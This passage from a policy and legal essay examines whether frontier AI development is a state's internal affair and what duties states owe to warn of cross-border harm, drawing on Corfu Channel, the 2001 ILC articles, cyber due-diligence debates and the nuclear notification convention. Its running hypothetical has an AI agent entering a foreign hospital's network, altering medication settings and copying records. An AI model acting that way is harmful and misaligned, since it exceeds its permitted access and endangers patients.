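This is the clearest form of the progress claim, but it rests on equality between states and on open trade. China is asking other countries to keep supplying chips, share knowledge and publish their models, whereas non-interference requires them to stay out. A person can believe that every country has an equal right to AI without believing that a country may conceal an accident.

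China has not always granted other states the freedom it asks for. In October 2025 it announced that exporters would need case-by-case approval to supply rare earths for making the most advanced chips or for AI research with potential military uses. Trump threatened an additional tariff of 100 per cent, and China suspended the rules the following month. Both governments thus treated the other's export controls as an attack while defending their own as a sovereign choice.

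The Chinese texts emphasize sovereignty, but their passages on information give some support to B. The 2023 initiative calls for more exchange of information on AI governance and supports discussions at the UN about an international institution to govern AI. The 2025 action plan calls the UN the "main channel" and proposes to promote the sharing of information about AI safety risks and the development of an emergency response to them. CADE's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) reports that an action plan on AI ethics, released in Shanghai in July 2026 with guidance from a Chinese ministry, also calls for closer cooperation on risk management.

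None of this obliges China to report anything. The action plan does not specify which risks a government should report, to whom or how quickly. The 2023 initiative calls for decisions on AI governance to be made by consensus, which would let China block any rule it disliked. A state can easily support a UN institution and still protect its sovereignty, as long as the institution cannot act against a member without that member's agreement.

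The same question applies to the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China has founded in Shanghai. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Venezuela among the countries that signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) describes the body as an independent intergovernmental organisation that is to promote cooperation and global governance.

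Xiong's sympathetic commentary *When the South Writes Its Own AI Rules* (2026) reports that the organisation names "respect for sovereignty" as a basic principle. Xiong takes "sovereignty" here to express mainly a wish to avoid depending on a single foreign supplier, and presents the organisation as a place to build computing capacity and skills, in contrast to Western bodies that concentrate on frontier risks. If this is right, members may have little reason to discuss incident reports there, even without a norm against prying.

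### The European Union

European Union law does not leave the regulation of frontier AI to the developer's home state. The AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based or the model was trained. A company in California that offers its model in Germany must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of its training data. If the model counts as posing systemic risk, the company must also assess and reduce that risk, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such risk if the developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train the model.

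Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties. It can request documents and other information from a developer, evaluate a model if that information is not enough, and require the developer to reduce a risk or take the model off the market. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, including for ignoring a request or answering it misleadingly.

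This directly conflicts with the information claim. When the Commission asks how a company tested a model before release, it is asking about work done in another country under that country's laws. It can also ask about the training process and the safeguards. The Commission does not need the home government's permission, because its request goes to the company. The company's duty arises from its decision to sell in Europe, so the EU can maintain that it is governing only its own market.

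The Act doesn't apply in some of the areas where an appeal to internal affairs would be strongest. It exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also generally excludes research and testing before a product reaches the market, so it largely doesn't cover a model that a company in A trains and keeps to itself. Nor does the Act directly restrict progress, since a developer can keep training larger models and stay out of Europe. EU member states regard national security as each government's sole responsibility, and would be unlikely to give outsiders information about it that they withhold from the Commission.

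American officials have objected to this kind of reach. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. A presidential memorandum later that month, mainly about foreign taxes and fines on these companies, called such measures violations of American sovereignty and said they expose sensitive American information to regulators who may be hostile. The memorandum does not single out the AI Act, and it also makes ordinary complaints about lost revenue and jobs. But it is about as close as the US government has come to explicitly claiming that foreign regulators are meddling in American affairs, and it covers both the regulation of companies and the information they must hand over.

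The complaint is hard to reconcile with the advice Kratsios gave in New Delhi a year later, when he urged governments to keep AI policy under their own control. It also fits poorly with American practice. A 2024 law required the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok to sell it or lose access to the American market. TikTok is not a frontier model, but the law, like the AI Act, set a condition for market access. Its condition was stricter, because it required a change of ownership where the EU requires documents. Washington and Brussels therefore both accept, in effect, that a government may set conditions for access to its market, and they disagree about how much it may ask.

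At the Security Council in 2025, EU members did not describe AI development as an internal affair. According to the United Nations transcript, the French representative warned that competing sets of rules would deepen digital divides and called for "a common governance architecture" based on international law. Denmark supported a cohesive global framework. Both countries have a commercial interest in common rules, which would spare European companies from bearing the costs of regulation alone.

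### States without frontier developers

Most governments have no frontier AI company to protect, but an incident with a frontier model could harm hospitals in many of their countries, so they have an obvious interest in being warned. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), published by the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, cites a UN finding that 118 countries did not take part in any of the major international initiatives on AI governance. These countries usually learn about the models from the companies that sell them, or from the news.

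At the Security Council, several governments asked for more insight into what developers do. According to the United Nations transcript, Panama's foreign minister said that private development "cannot continue to escape public scrutiny" and called for independent audits. Sierra Leone's representative called for a global framework to limit the harm that a few countries and companies with "such immense power" could do to everyone else. Somalia's president asked the Council to support regular monitoring of emerging AI threats and to invest in early warning. He was thinking more of weapons, disinformation and sabotage of peace talks than of a runaway software agent, but a system that monitored those threats might well detect such an agent too.

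India's diplomat George (2025) said in *UNSC Open Debate on 'Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security'* that AI standards should take account of "interdependence across borders". UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a similar point in Shanghai in July 2026, when, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he said that a handful of countries or companies cannot govern the technology and that every nation needs a say.

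These governments also speak of sovereignty. Algeria's foreign minister told the Council that the global discussion of AI governance must address sovereignty, which he linked to control over data and protection against cyberattacks. He also said that Africa refuses to be a "lab rat" for new technologies. For a country that imports its AI, sovereignty is a reason to demand information from abroad, because a ministry that does not know which foreign system is running in its hospitals has little control over those hospitals.

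Stauffacher proposes a division of labour that would leave most of this sovereignty intact. He argues that governments have tried to regulate AI as a whole when they needed to agree only on the points where national systems collide. His model is the reform of banking after 2008, when governments agreed on common standards for banks whose failure could endanger the global system and left the rest of banking to national regulators. For AI he suggests three layers:

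- a binding agreement on extreme risks that cross borders, where people lose control of the most capable systems or someone uses them for a biological, cyber or military attack
- voluntary technical cooperation, for example on testing methods, documentation and common formats for incident reports
- full national discretion over everything else, including rules on deployment, content, data and industrial policy

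The binding layer would apply only to systems that are trained with more than a threshold of roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ floating-point operations and also show abilities well beyond the previous state of the art. The computation threshold is ten to a hundred times the EU's. Stauffacher wants the UN scientific panel to review it regularly, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computation. In return for accepting the obligations, states without frontier developers would get help adapting open models and pooling computing power. He compares this to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which paired restrictions with a promise to share peaceful technology. He warns that many developing countries feel the nuclear powers never properly kept that promise.

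Stauffacher argues that sovereign states could accept the agreement because a promise to avoid outcomes that would endanger every country's development does not meaningfully constrain any country's development. That is true for most states, since they would never come near the threshold. But the agreement would constrain the very models that the United States and China are racing to build, and a president who opposes anything that could "control or stifle" the technology would probably see it as a limit on progress. The proposal accommodates the progress claim by confining the exception to a few catastrophic risks, but the two leading states would still have to give up part of that claim.

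The proposal would do little for the hospital in B. If the agent runs on a model below the threshold, the binding layer does not cover it, even if patients die. Stauffacher places common formats for incident reports in the voluntary layer, so B could at best expect a well-organised report from a government that chose to send one. He distinguishes sovereignty over infrastructure, the capability to train models, and regulation. The last two correspond fairly closely to the progress and regulation claims, but he has no separate category for a state's freedom to withhold information. Yet governments could agree to warn each other of serious incidents without agreeing on a computing threshold.

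### What the UN panel and Dialogue may discuss

Governments do not appear to regard frontier AI development as a purely internal matter, since they have put it on the UN agenda. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

The panel consists of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. It publishes an annual report summarising existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, which may inform policy but not prescribe it. The panel has no power to inspect laboratories or obtain company records, so it has nothing to summarise about an incident unless developers publish what went wrong.

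The Dialogue is an annual meeting of governments and other participants. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* lists the meeting's subjects as the safe development of AI systems, gaps in capacity between countries, the compatibility of national rules, and the social and economic effects of the technology. Safe development covers how developers build their systems as well as what the systems do abroad, so B could use the meeting to ask how developers in A test their agents, and A could not fairly object that the subject is off limits. However, A is not obliged to reply, and because the meeting is annual, it cannot help a hospital with a server problem that night.

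The General Assembly confined both the panel and the Dialogue to the non-military domain. As a result, the Arms Control Association observed, delegates at the Dialogue's opening meeting in September 2025 left military uses aside and discussed social, economic and scientific questions. This limit is hard to apply to frontier models because a company may sell the same model to hospitals and to an army. If A's armed forces had operated the agent, A could reasonably say that the incident did not belong in the Dialogue, and it could still be tempted to say so if a private company had operated the agent on a model that the army also uses.

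Governments still discuss military AI internationally despite this exclusion. The Security Council took it up the day before the Dialogue opened, and Slovenia's president asked the Secretary-General to brief the Council regularly on AI developments that affect peace and security. Unlike the panel and the Dialogue, the Council can bind states, but the United States, China and Russia can each veto its resolutions. Russia told the same meeting that military AI belongs in specialised disarmament bodies open to more countries. According to the United Nations transcript, its representative objected mainly to the number of Western states on the Council and to summits that left out most developing countries. Russia was disputing which governments get to set the rules, and it wanted the UN as a whole to coordinate them.

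### What remains of the first premise

Of the American, Chinese and European positions described above, only China's 2023 initiative uses the words "internal affairs", where they refer to AI that one state uses against another. The American memorandum on foreign fines explicitly appeals to sovereignty, which amounts to much the same as a charge of interference. Russia comes close when it asks, in the UN transcript, for discussions based on "respect for state sovereignty and compliance with national laws by AI developers", although this does not specify which nation's laws a developer must follow abroad. Trump's remarks in Shenzhen and China's complaints about chip controls resemble appeals to non-interference because they tell outsiders not to intervene, but the reasons behind them are competition and unequal access to technology, which would exist even if no norm of non-interference had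 been written down.

As a claim about regulation, the idea that frontier AI development is an internal affair fails for products that cross a border. The EU, China and the United States all set conditions for foreign technology on their own markets, and China's initiative expressly directs suppliers to obey local law. The claim holds up better for models that have not left the developer's premises. Even the AI Act mostly does not cover these models, and no international body has authority over them. A cannot rely on this distinction for the agent in the hospital, because its operator had already deployed it where B's laws apply.

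The two governments that matter most strongly support the progress claim, but each makes it on its own behalf. Washington restricts China's access to chips, and Beijing has been ready to restrict chipmakers' access to minerals, so neither treats another state's AI development as off limits to outsiders. This weakens the claim as evidence of a shared norm. It remains a serious political obstacle to any agreement that would slow training, but a request for an agent's name and the list of accounts it entered would not do that.

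The argument from non-interference depends on the claim that information about frontier AI development is an internal affair, and this is where the evidence that governments see it that way is weakest. The EU requires foreign developers by law to provide information. China's action plan recommends sharing information about safety risks, and the United States has proposed notification to its main rival. The American complaint about foreign regulators holding sensitive data does support the claim, but it concerns what regulators can force companies to reveal, and a warning from one government to another would not have to contain such data. An official in A who told B that the incident was an internal affair would be going further than Washington or Beijing has in any of these statements. However, none of the statements gives B a right to be told.

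## The duty to prevent harm abroad and to warn of it

State A can regulate its AI companies largely as it likes, but it must take some care that what leaves its territory does not harm other states. Judges and arbitrators worked out this duty in disputes over factory fumes and sea mines, and lawyers now argue about whether it extends to software. After the attack on the hospital, state B would want to know whether A had a duty to prevent the intrusion and a duty to warn of it. The law is much more developed on prevention than on warning.

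### Fumes from a Canadian smelter

A lead and zinc smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, stood a few miles north of the border with the United States. In the 1920s its Canadian owner expanded production, and sulphur dioxide drifted down the Columbia River valley and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. The US government took up the farmers' case. In a 1935 treaty, Canada agreed to pay 350,000 dollars for damage up to the start of 1932 and to let three arbitrators deal with later damage.

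The arbitrators awarded another $78,000 in 1938 and gave their final decision in 1941. They held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state. This rule applied only if the consequences were serious and there was "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury (Dasgupta and Gupta, 2025, *Duty to Notify an Impending Disaster on Earth and in Outer Space*). The arbitrators ordered the smelter to stop causing damage in Washington and set limits on its emissions that varied with the weather.

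The arbitrators found no earlier international ruling on air pollution, so they drew on the US Supreme Court's decisions in disputes between American states, as the 1935 treaty allowed. Canada had also agreed in advance to pay whatever they awarded. The decision, though famous, is therefore a rather narrow precedent. It has lasted because it held a government responsible for the lawful business of a private company, which is also A's situation. It set no rule on warnings, because the farmers already knew about the fumes from the smell.

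### Mines in the Corfu Channel

On 22 October 1946, four British warships sailed through the strait between the Greek island of Corfu and the Albanian coast, inside Albania's territorial waters. Two destroyers struck mines, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain took Albania to the International Court of Justice, which in 1949 held Albania responsible by eleven votes to five.

The Court held Albania responsible because the Albanian government knew about the minefield and warned nobody. It did not find that Albania had laid the mines, and it never established who had. Albania denied knowing about the minefield, so the case depended on how Britain could prove that it did.

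The judges said that a state's control over its territory does not by itself show that it knew, or ought to have known, of a wrongful act there, or shift the burden of proof. But a state with exclusive control also controls most of the evidence, so the victim may rely on inferences from indirect evidence, as long as these leave no room for reasonable doubt.

The judges decided that nobody could have laid the mines without the Albanian government's knowledge, for two reasons. First, Albania had been watching the strait closely. It had fired on British cruisers there in May 1946 and had insisted that foreign ships ask permission to pass. Second, naval experts whom the Court sent to the coast concluded that normal lookouts at the Albanian posts would have noticed the minelaying.

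Albania's duty to warn therefore depended on knowing that there was a dangerous minefield in its waters, but not on knowing who had laid it or why. The Court said that Albania should have announced the minefield to shipping in general and warned the approaching warships. Even if the mines had been laid only the night before, Albania would have had time to warn the ships, because its lookouts reported them almost two hours before the first explosion.

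The judges based the duty on three principles: "elementary considerations of humanity", which they considered even more exacting in peace than in war; the freedom of shipping; and every state's obligation not to knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. They could not rely on the 1907 convention on naval mines because it applied only in wartime.

Lawyers still disagree about how far this last obligation reaches. *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* (2023), an article based partly on a meeting of experts at the London think tank Chatham House, notes that Albania conceded the point in its written pleadings, so the two sides never argued about it and the Court did not explain the obligation's source. The article also cites the lawyer Sarah Heathcote, who reads the earlier case law as limiting such duties to the protection of established rights. The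 right at issue in the strait was that of ships to pass peacefully through another state's waters.

### The 2001 articles

The most detailed attempt to turn these duties into rules comes from the International Law Commission, a body of legal experts that drafts and codifies international law for the UN. In 1978 it began work on harm from lawful activities, and in 2001 it completed 19 articles on preventing such harm, which it explained in its *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001).

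The origin state must take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm to other states, or at least to minimise the risk. Significant harm is more than detectable but need not be serious. The duty covers a small chance of disaster as well as a large chance of lesser harm. The standard is due diligence, so the state must make a reasonable effort but does not guarantee success. How much effort is reasonable depends on the danger and the state's resources, and the state must keep up with changes in technology.

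Article 1 limits these duties to harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". The Commission wanted to exclude harm from monetary or social policy because including it would have made the subject unmanageable. It therefore required the harm to follow from a physical quality of the activity itself. For example, a weapons depot falls under the articles because it might explode, but not because someone might use the weapons in a war.

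The requirement that the activity be physical fits software badly. A fire at a data centre near a border would be covered, but an agent's commands cause harm through what they instruct another computer to do. If a patient in B received the wrong dose, the injury would be physical, but the activity in A probably would not be physical in the Commission's sense.

If the articles did apply, Article 8 would require A to notify B as soon as an assessment showed a risk of significant harm. A would have to give B the assessment and the technical information behind it, and wait up to six months for B's reply before authorising the activity. B could not veto the activity. The rule also covers activities that private companies plan. It suits a dam or a chemical plant with a few neighbouring states, but a company can sell an AI agent in a hundred countries, and the model might be out of date by the end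 of a six-month wait.

A state that has not been notified of a risk can use Article 11. If B had reasonable grounds to believe that an activity in A endangered it, B could send A a documented explanation and ask it to reconsider whether it had anything to notify. A could still conclude that it did not, but it would have to give its reasons and, if B was not satisfied, consult B.

Article 17 covers emergencies and would be the most useful rule for a hospital during an attack. It requires the origin state to notify the states at risk without delay, by the fastest means it has, and to give them all relevant information available.

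Under Article 14, a state may withhold information that is vital to its national security or to protecting industrial secrets, or that concerns intellectual property. A developer's training methods would easily qualify. But the state must still provide as much information as it can in good faith, which according to the International Law Commission includes a general description of the risk and of the type and extent of harm. The commentary calls Article 14 a narrow exception to the duties in Articles 8, 12 and 13, which cover advance notification, the continuing exchange of information and information for the public, but it does not mention emergency notification. A could argue that Article 14 is worded generally enough to cover emergencies too, but even then it could hardly use a trade secret as a reason to say nothing.

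### What is custom and what is only proposed

The 2001 articles are not a treaty. Pemmaraju, who guided the final drafting, writes in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2023) that the UN General Assembly took note of them, which creates no obligations. The International Law Commission's overview, *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* (last updated in July 2015), lists no treaty based on them. B can therefore rely on an article only if that article restates customary law.

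Brunnée and Schrijver (2023), in *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Global Commons*, call the prevention of harm the central rule of international environmental law, and cite a series of International Court of Justice rulings since 1996 that confirmed it. In 2015 the Court added that a state must assess a planned activity that might seriously damage a neighbour's environment. If the assessment confirms the risk, the state must notify and consult the neighbour where this is necessary to decide on precautions. The Court relied on the duty again in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change.

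| Duty | How firm it is | Whether it helps the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowingly allowing one's territory to be used against other states' rights | Stated as a general principle in 1949; its reach is disputed | Yes, if it extends to software |
| Preventing significant environmental harm across borders | Custom | No |
| Assessing such a risk and notifying the states exposed to it | Custom for environmental risks; the six-month procedure is a proposal | No |
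| Warning of emergencies | Well established for the environment and binding under some treaties, for instance on nuclear accidents; no general treaty | Mainly through the Corfu Channel judgment |
| Warning of a disaster that comes from elsewhere | A proposal | It would, if another government noticed the agent |

The last row refers to Dasgupta and Gupta's argument that any state that knows of an impending disaster should have to warn those at risk, even if the danger doesn't come from its own territory. They see this as an emerging rule but acknowledge that no comprehensive treaty contains it. Under such a rule, an ally of B whose intelligence service spotted the agent would have to warn B. At present, the ally can choose whether to do so.

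### Due diligence in cyberspace

States have argued about the same question over hacking for more than a decade. In 2015 a UN group of governmental experts agreed that states "should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts" involving information technology. A later group reaffirmed this in 2021 and said it raised the expectation that a state would take reasonable steps, within its capacity, to end such activity. The experts called it a voluntary norm of responsible behaviour and wrote "should" rather than the "must" of a legal rule.

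An internationally wrongful act is normally the act of a state, so the norm, read literally, also does not cover a company whose agent breaks into a hospital by mistake. The 1949 judgment used broader wording, referring to acts contrary to the rights of other states. According to *'Handle with Care'* (Coco and Dias, 2024), these include acts by private persons for which no state is responsible.

By 2023 more than 25 governments had described due diligence in cyberspace as a binding obligation, according to *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace*. They included France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Japan, Estonia, Norway, Switzerland and Costa Rica, and most cited the Corfu Channel case. Argentina said that no such obligation existed. Israel, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States said in various ways that they did not yet see a customary rule. Canada reserved its position.

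The American position matters most for AI because so many frontier developers are based in the United States. The US government has said that a state notified of harmful activity coming from its territory must take reasonable steps to address it, although it regards this as policy, not law. In May 2021, criminals using ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, forced an American fuel pipeline to close. President Biden said there was no evidence that the Russian government was behind the attack, but that Russia had "some responsibility to deal with this" because the group was based there. After taking that position, it would be awkward for the US government to tell B that it had no responsibility to deal with an American company's agent.

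Scholars are divided along similar lines. Tomohiro Mikanagi cites the Corfu Channel judgment, the Alabama arbitration of 1872 and a 2007 judgment on genocide in Bosnia in support of a binding duty. Henning Lahmann relies on a 2010 judgment about pulp mills on the Uruguay River, in which the International Court of Justice traced the principle of prevention to the diligence a state owes in its territory. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a widely used study of how international law applies to cyber operations, also treats the duty as binding.

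Neil McDonald replies that the pulp mills judgment identified such duties only within environmental law. He and others regard due diligence as a standard for judging whether a state has met a specific obligation, so anyone who invokes it must first name that obligation. In the Bosnia case, the Court declined to say whether states have a general duty to prevent others from breaking international law. Coco and Dias partly accept this point. They describe a "patchwork" of separate duties that require diligence, and argue that at least two, the Corfu Channel principle and the duty to prevent cross-border harm, apply to AI.

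The sceptics have the stronger case on the duty to prevent cross-border harm, because among the states that treat cyber due diligence as binding, only Costa Rica and Norway had invoked that duty. The Corfu Channel principle has much wider support, but it would be hard to claim that a rule binds the United States and the United Kingdom when both have openly said they don't see one.

Those who accept the duty also disagree about what a state must know for it to apply. New Zealand would apply it only if the state actually knew of the activity, and Japan mentions a credible notification from another state as the minimum. The Czech Republic, Norway, Romania, Sweden and Switzerland include cases where the state should have known. The Tallinn experts agreed with the wider standard, but thought the duty covers only harm with "serious adverse consequences" and requires a state to stop an operation,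 not to prevent it.

A duty to stop an operation is different from a duty to warn of it. State A could fulfil the first by ordering the company to switch off the agent, without contacting State B. In the debate on cyberspace, notification mostly means a request for help from the victim to the origin state, while warnings from the origin state to the victim get much less attention.

### The hospital in three variants

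**The origin state knows.** Suppose the company calls A's cybersecurity agency while the agent is still changing settings on the server that handles medication orders, and the agency tells nobody in B. The Corfu Channel judgment supports B's case quite well, because A knew of a danger to life, had time to warn and kept silent. B would not have to prove that A sent the agent, just as Britain did not have to prove who laid the mines.

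A could reply that the mines lay in Albanian waters, whereas the agent did its damage in B through a server in a third country, but this is not very convincing because the company runs the agent from A and the harm therefore begins there. A could argue more convincingly that the British ships had a recognised right of passage, whereas states disagree about whether an intrusion into a computer violates the sovereignty of the state where the computer stands. The question is harder when the intrusion results from a private company's mistake. B can still cite the considerations of humanity, since patients who might receive the wrong medicine need a warning as much as sailors approaching a minefield. This argument does not depend on a theory of sovereignty in cyberspace.

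B's case for a duty to warn is therefore strong if A treats due diligence as law. If A takes the American view, the case is reasonable but uncertain, because no international court has applied the 1949 judgment to software. The case is weaker for a near miss, because no danger remains for A to warn of once the company has switched the agent off.

The warning could be short. Albania had to announce the minefield but did not have to explain it. Similarly, A would have to tell B that an AI agent was in the hospital's network, which server it was using and what it had changed. If the agent had altered medication settings, A would have to say so even after the company had shut the agent down, because the settings would still endanger patients. Nothing in the judgment suggests that A would owe B an account of how the developer trained the model.

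State A may have reasons for silence unrelated to non-interference. If its intelligence service discovered the agent, warning B would reveal what the service can detect. *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* cites leaked American documents as a sign that states quite often know of malicious activity and deliberately do nothing. Protecting intelligence capabilities might justify hiding how A found out, but it is a poor reason for leaving a hospital in danger.

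**Only the company knows.** The company's engineers notice the intrusion and decide to wait for their lawyers before reporting it. These rules bind only states, so they place no duty on the engineers, though A's or B's own law may. A's government has no duty to warn of an intrusion it does not know about. B could not prove that A's government knew merely by showing that the company is based in A, because the Court rejected that inference in 1949.

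B would have to argue that A should have known. Coco and Dias offer some support for this. They argue that AI is known to fail in situations it wasn't trained for, so a state can be taken to know of harm from such uses. But this stretches the idea of knowledge. A may well know that agents sometimes misuse passwords without knowing that one is doing so in a particular hospital tonight. Knowing the general risk gives A a reason to regulate agents, but A can warn B only if it knows about the specific incident.

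B's better complaint is that A had no system for finding out about accidents. Under the 2001 articles, a state must regulate hazardous businesses and enforce the rules, though it does not have to run the businesses itself. In the Alabama arbitration, the United States complained that Britain had failed to stop a private shipyard from supplying a warship to the Confederacy during the American Civil War. Britain argued that it owed only the care that governments ordinarily take in domestic matters. The arbitrators objected that a neutral state must amend its laws when they are insufficient. After a fire at a Sandoz warehouse near Basel polluted the Rhine in 1986, the Swiss government acknowledged that it had not regulated its chemical and pharmaceutical companies carefully enough. If A lets companies operate powerful agents without requiring them to report accidents, B could accuse it of a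 similar failure. That would be a breach of the duty of prevention, if that duty extends to AI, rather than of a duty to warn.

How much A should have known may depend on whether it is home to the developer or only to the operator. The International Law Commission faced a similar problem after the 1984 Bhopal disaster, when gas escaped from an Indian plant that an American company controlled. According to Pemmaraju, a 1989 proposal would have held a state accountable only if it knew of the risk or had the means to know of it. A later version presumed such knowledge unless evidence showed otherwise, and developing countries objected that they often could not assess what a foreign corporation was doing. A country whose small software firm rents an American or Chinese model could reasonably make the same objection.

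B can largely solve the problem of knowledge by tracing the server and sending A a credible notice. Even governments that regard due diligence as voluntary expect a state to act once it has received such a notice. But B can send one only after it has discovered the intrusion on its own.

**The agent only steals data.** In this variant, the agent copies patient records but leaves the medication server alone, so there are no physical consequences and the 2001 articles do not apply. Coco and Dias argue that the underlying customary duty is wider than the articles and covers the theft of private data. They cite state practice on lost revenue, anxiety about possible nuclear damage and the cost of relocating people. These examples show that states have sometimes recognized harm beyond injury and destruction, but they come from disputes over boundaries or physical dangers, so they are weak support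 for a rule on copied files.

B might have a stronger claim under the Corfu Channel principle because it does not require physical damage, but B would need to show that the copying violated one of its rights. France would probably accept that the copying violated B's sovereignty, at least if a state had done it, but Britain probably would not. B could also invoke its patients' right to privacy, but it would still have to show that the theft was serious enough, and governments have not agreed on a threshold. The considerations of humanity carry less weight when nobody's life is in danger.

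Even if A knew of the theft, its legal duty to warn would be doubtful, and if only the company knew, there would almost certainly be no duty. That is unfortunate, because a hospital may never notice that someone has copied its records, though it may notice within hours that its pharmacy has stopped working.

### Whether the duty would require surveillance

Critics of a general duty worry that it would encourage surveillance. If a state is liable for whatever it should have known, it has a reason to watch everything its companies do, including customers' conversations with AI systems and the commands that agents carry out for them. *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* warns that authoritarian governments could use a duty to monitor networks as an excuse to control their citizens and companies. Some states worry about the cost, and that a victim would respond to an alleged failure with countermeasures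 even though it isn't settled what the duty requires.

Supporters reply that the duty requires only reasonable effort. A state does not break it just because an agent escaped notice, and a poor state has to do less than a rich one. The Tallinn experts saw no need for a government to monitor activity on its territory. Dias and Coco expect some monitoring, but they distinguish a broad scan for suspicious patterns from surveillance of what people say and do. In practice that distinction can be hard to maintain, because a system built for the scan can often carry out the surveillance too.

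The reply is more persuasive for AI companies than for the internet as a whole. A government looking for hackers has to search among millions of unknown users, whereas the operator of a commercial agent is usually a known business with records of what the agent did. State A can require these companies to report serious incidents and to name a contact who can be reached at night. It would then learn of the intrusion without reading any customer's conversations, although the report might contain personal data that State A would have to protect.

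A narrow rule based only on actual knowledge would avoid most of the surveillance problem, but it would reward governments for not asking about incidents. Albania lost its case partly because it had watched the strait so carefully. If A had no reporting law, it would rarely know of an incident and so would rarely have to warn anyone. The wider standard removes some of that advantage, but it leads to arguments about what a reasonable government would have noticed.

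## How states came to report nuclear accidents, epidemics and cyberattacks

Under general international law, B has only an uncertain claim to a warning from A. Governments removed much of that uncertainty for nuclear accidents with a treaty and for epidemics with binding regulations. For cyberattacks, they have agreed on little more than a list of contacts. The nuclear and health rules show that sovereignty is compatible with reporting duties, even for events as embarrassing to a government as a reactor fire or a hidden outbreak. But governments accepted these duties with many limits, most of which would matter for AI.

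### Sixty-eight hours after Chernobyl

Reactor 4 of the Chernobyl power plant, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at 1.23 a.m. on Saturday 26 April 1986. The Soviet authorities evacuated the nearby town of Pripyat the next afternoon but told no other country. On Monday morning, a worker at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, about 1,100 kilometres away, set off a radiation alarm. The managers at first suspected a leak at their own plant, but other Swedish stations also measured raised radiation levels. The mix of radioactive substances pointed to a reactor, and the wind had come from the Soviet Union.

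Swedish diplomats asked in Moscow whether there had been an accident, and officials said they knew of none. At nine that evening, almost 68 hours after the explosion, Soviet television broadcast a statement of a few sentences admitting that there had been one. Sweden got the information by asking, but it knew to ask only because its own instruments had detected radiation. Those readings also allowed it to disregard the first answer.

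The Soviet Union had not broken any specific treaty on reporting. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body, had published guidelines on such accidents a year earlier, but they were voluntary. On 14 May the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, accused Western governments and media of using the accident for an anti-Soviet campaign, which was close to complaining of interference. In the same speech he proposed an international system of prompt warning, so he evidently thought a government could resent foreign criticism and still accept a duty to report.

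### What the 1986 convention requires

The IAEA's members adopted a treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion, and the Soviet Union signed it that day. It took effect on 27 October, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). The Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) reproduces the text.

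The duty applies to accidents at facilities such as reactors, fuel plants and waste sites, including privately run ones. It arises only when radioactive material has escaped or is likely to escape, and the release has crossed or could cross a border in a way that could matter for another state's safety. A state therefore need not report an accident whose effects stay within its borders, or most near misses.

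The state must notify the countries at risk and the IAEA "forthwith", though it has no fixed deadline in hours. This first message covers what happened, when and where. The state must then promptly send details that help others protect themselves, such as the size and composition of the release, the weather, measurement results and the likely course of the accident. It need only send the data it has at the time, but it must send updates. It must also keep a contact point open around the clock and, as far as is reasonably practicable, answer further questions from affected states.

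These details are more about the release than the reactor. The state must give the known or assumed cause only as far as it is relevant to what crosses the border, and it may provide data in confidence. A similar rule for AI would require about as much disclosure as the Corfu Channel judgment. The state would have to share facts about the incident, but nothing about the model's training unless B needed it to stop the agent.

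Governments left nuclear weapons out of the duty to notify. The convention covers any reactor "wherever located", including those in submarines, but for accidents outside its list, states "may" notify others. The five recognised nuclear powers said in 1986 that they would do so voluntarily. Military secrecy explains the exemption better than a lack of danger to the neighbours, since a damaged warhead can scatter plutonium across a border. If A's armed forces had operated the agent in the hospital, A would probably want the same exemption from any treaty on AI incidents.

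States also kept control over enforcement. The state where the accident happens initially decides whether the accident meets the conditions, and the convention provides for no inspections or penalties. Disputes can go to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice, but a state may opt out of both when it joins, as the Soviet Union, the United States and China did.

In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that does not occur naturally. French and German institutes calculated that it had probably come from the southern Urals, where Russia runs the Mayak nuclear complex. Russia denied that Mayak was the source, and no state reported an accident. The levels over Europe were too low to harm anyone, so Russia may not have been required to notify other states even if the release was Russian. Other governments could detect the cloud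 and roughly locate its origin, but no state admitted to the release.

Under the convention, a party that has no nuclear programme but borders a nuclear state outside the treaty can also ask the IAEA to study how to set up a radiation monitoring system. The drafters did not want such countries to depend entirely on their neighbours to warn them of an accident.

### SARS and the rules on epidemics

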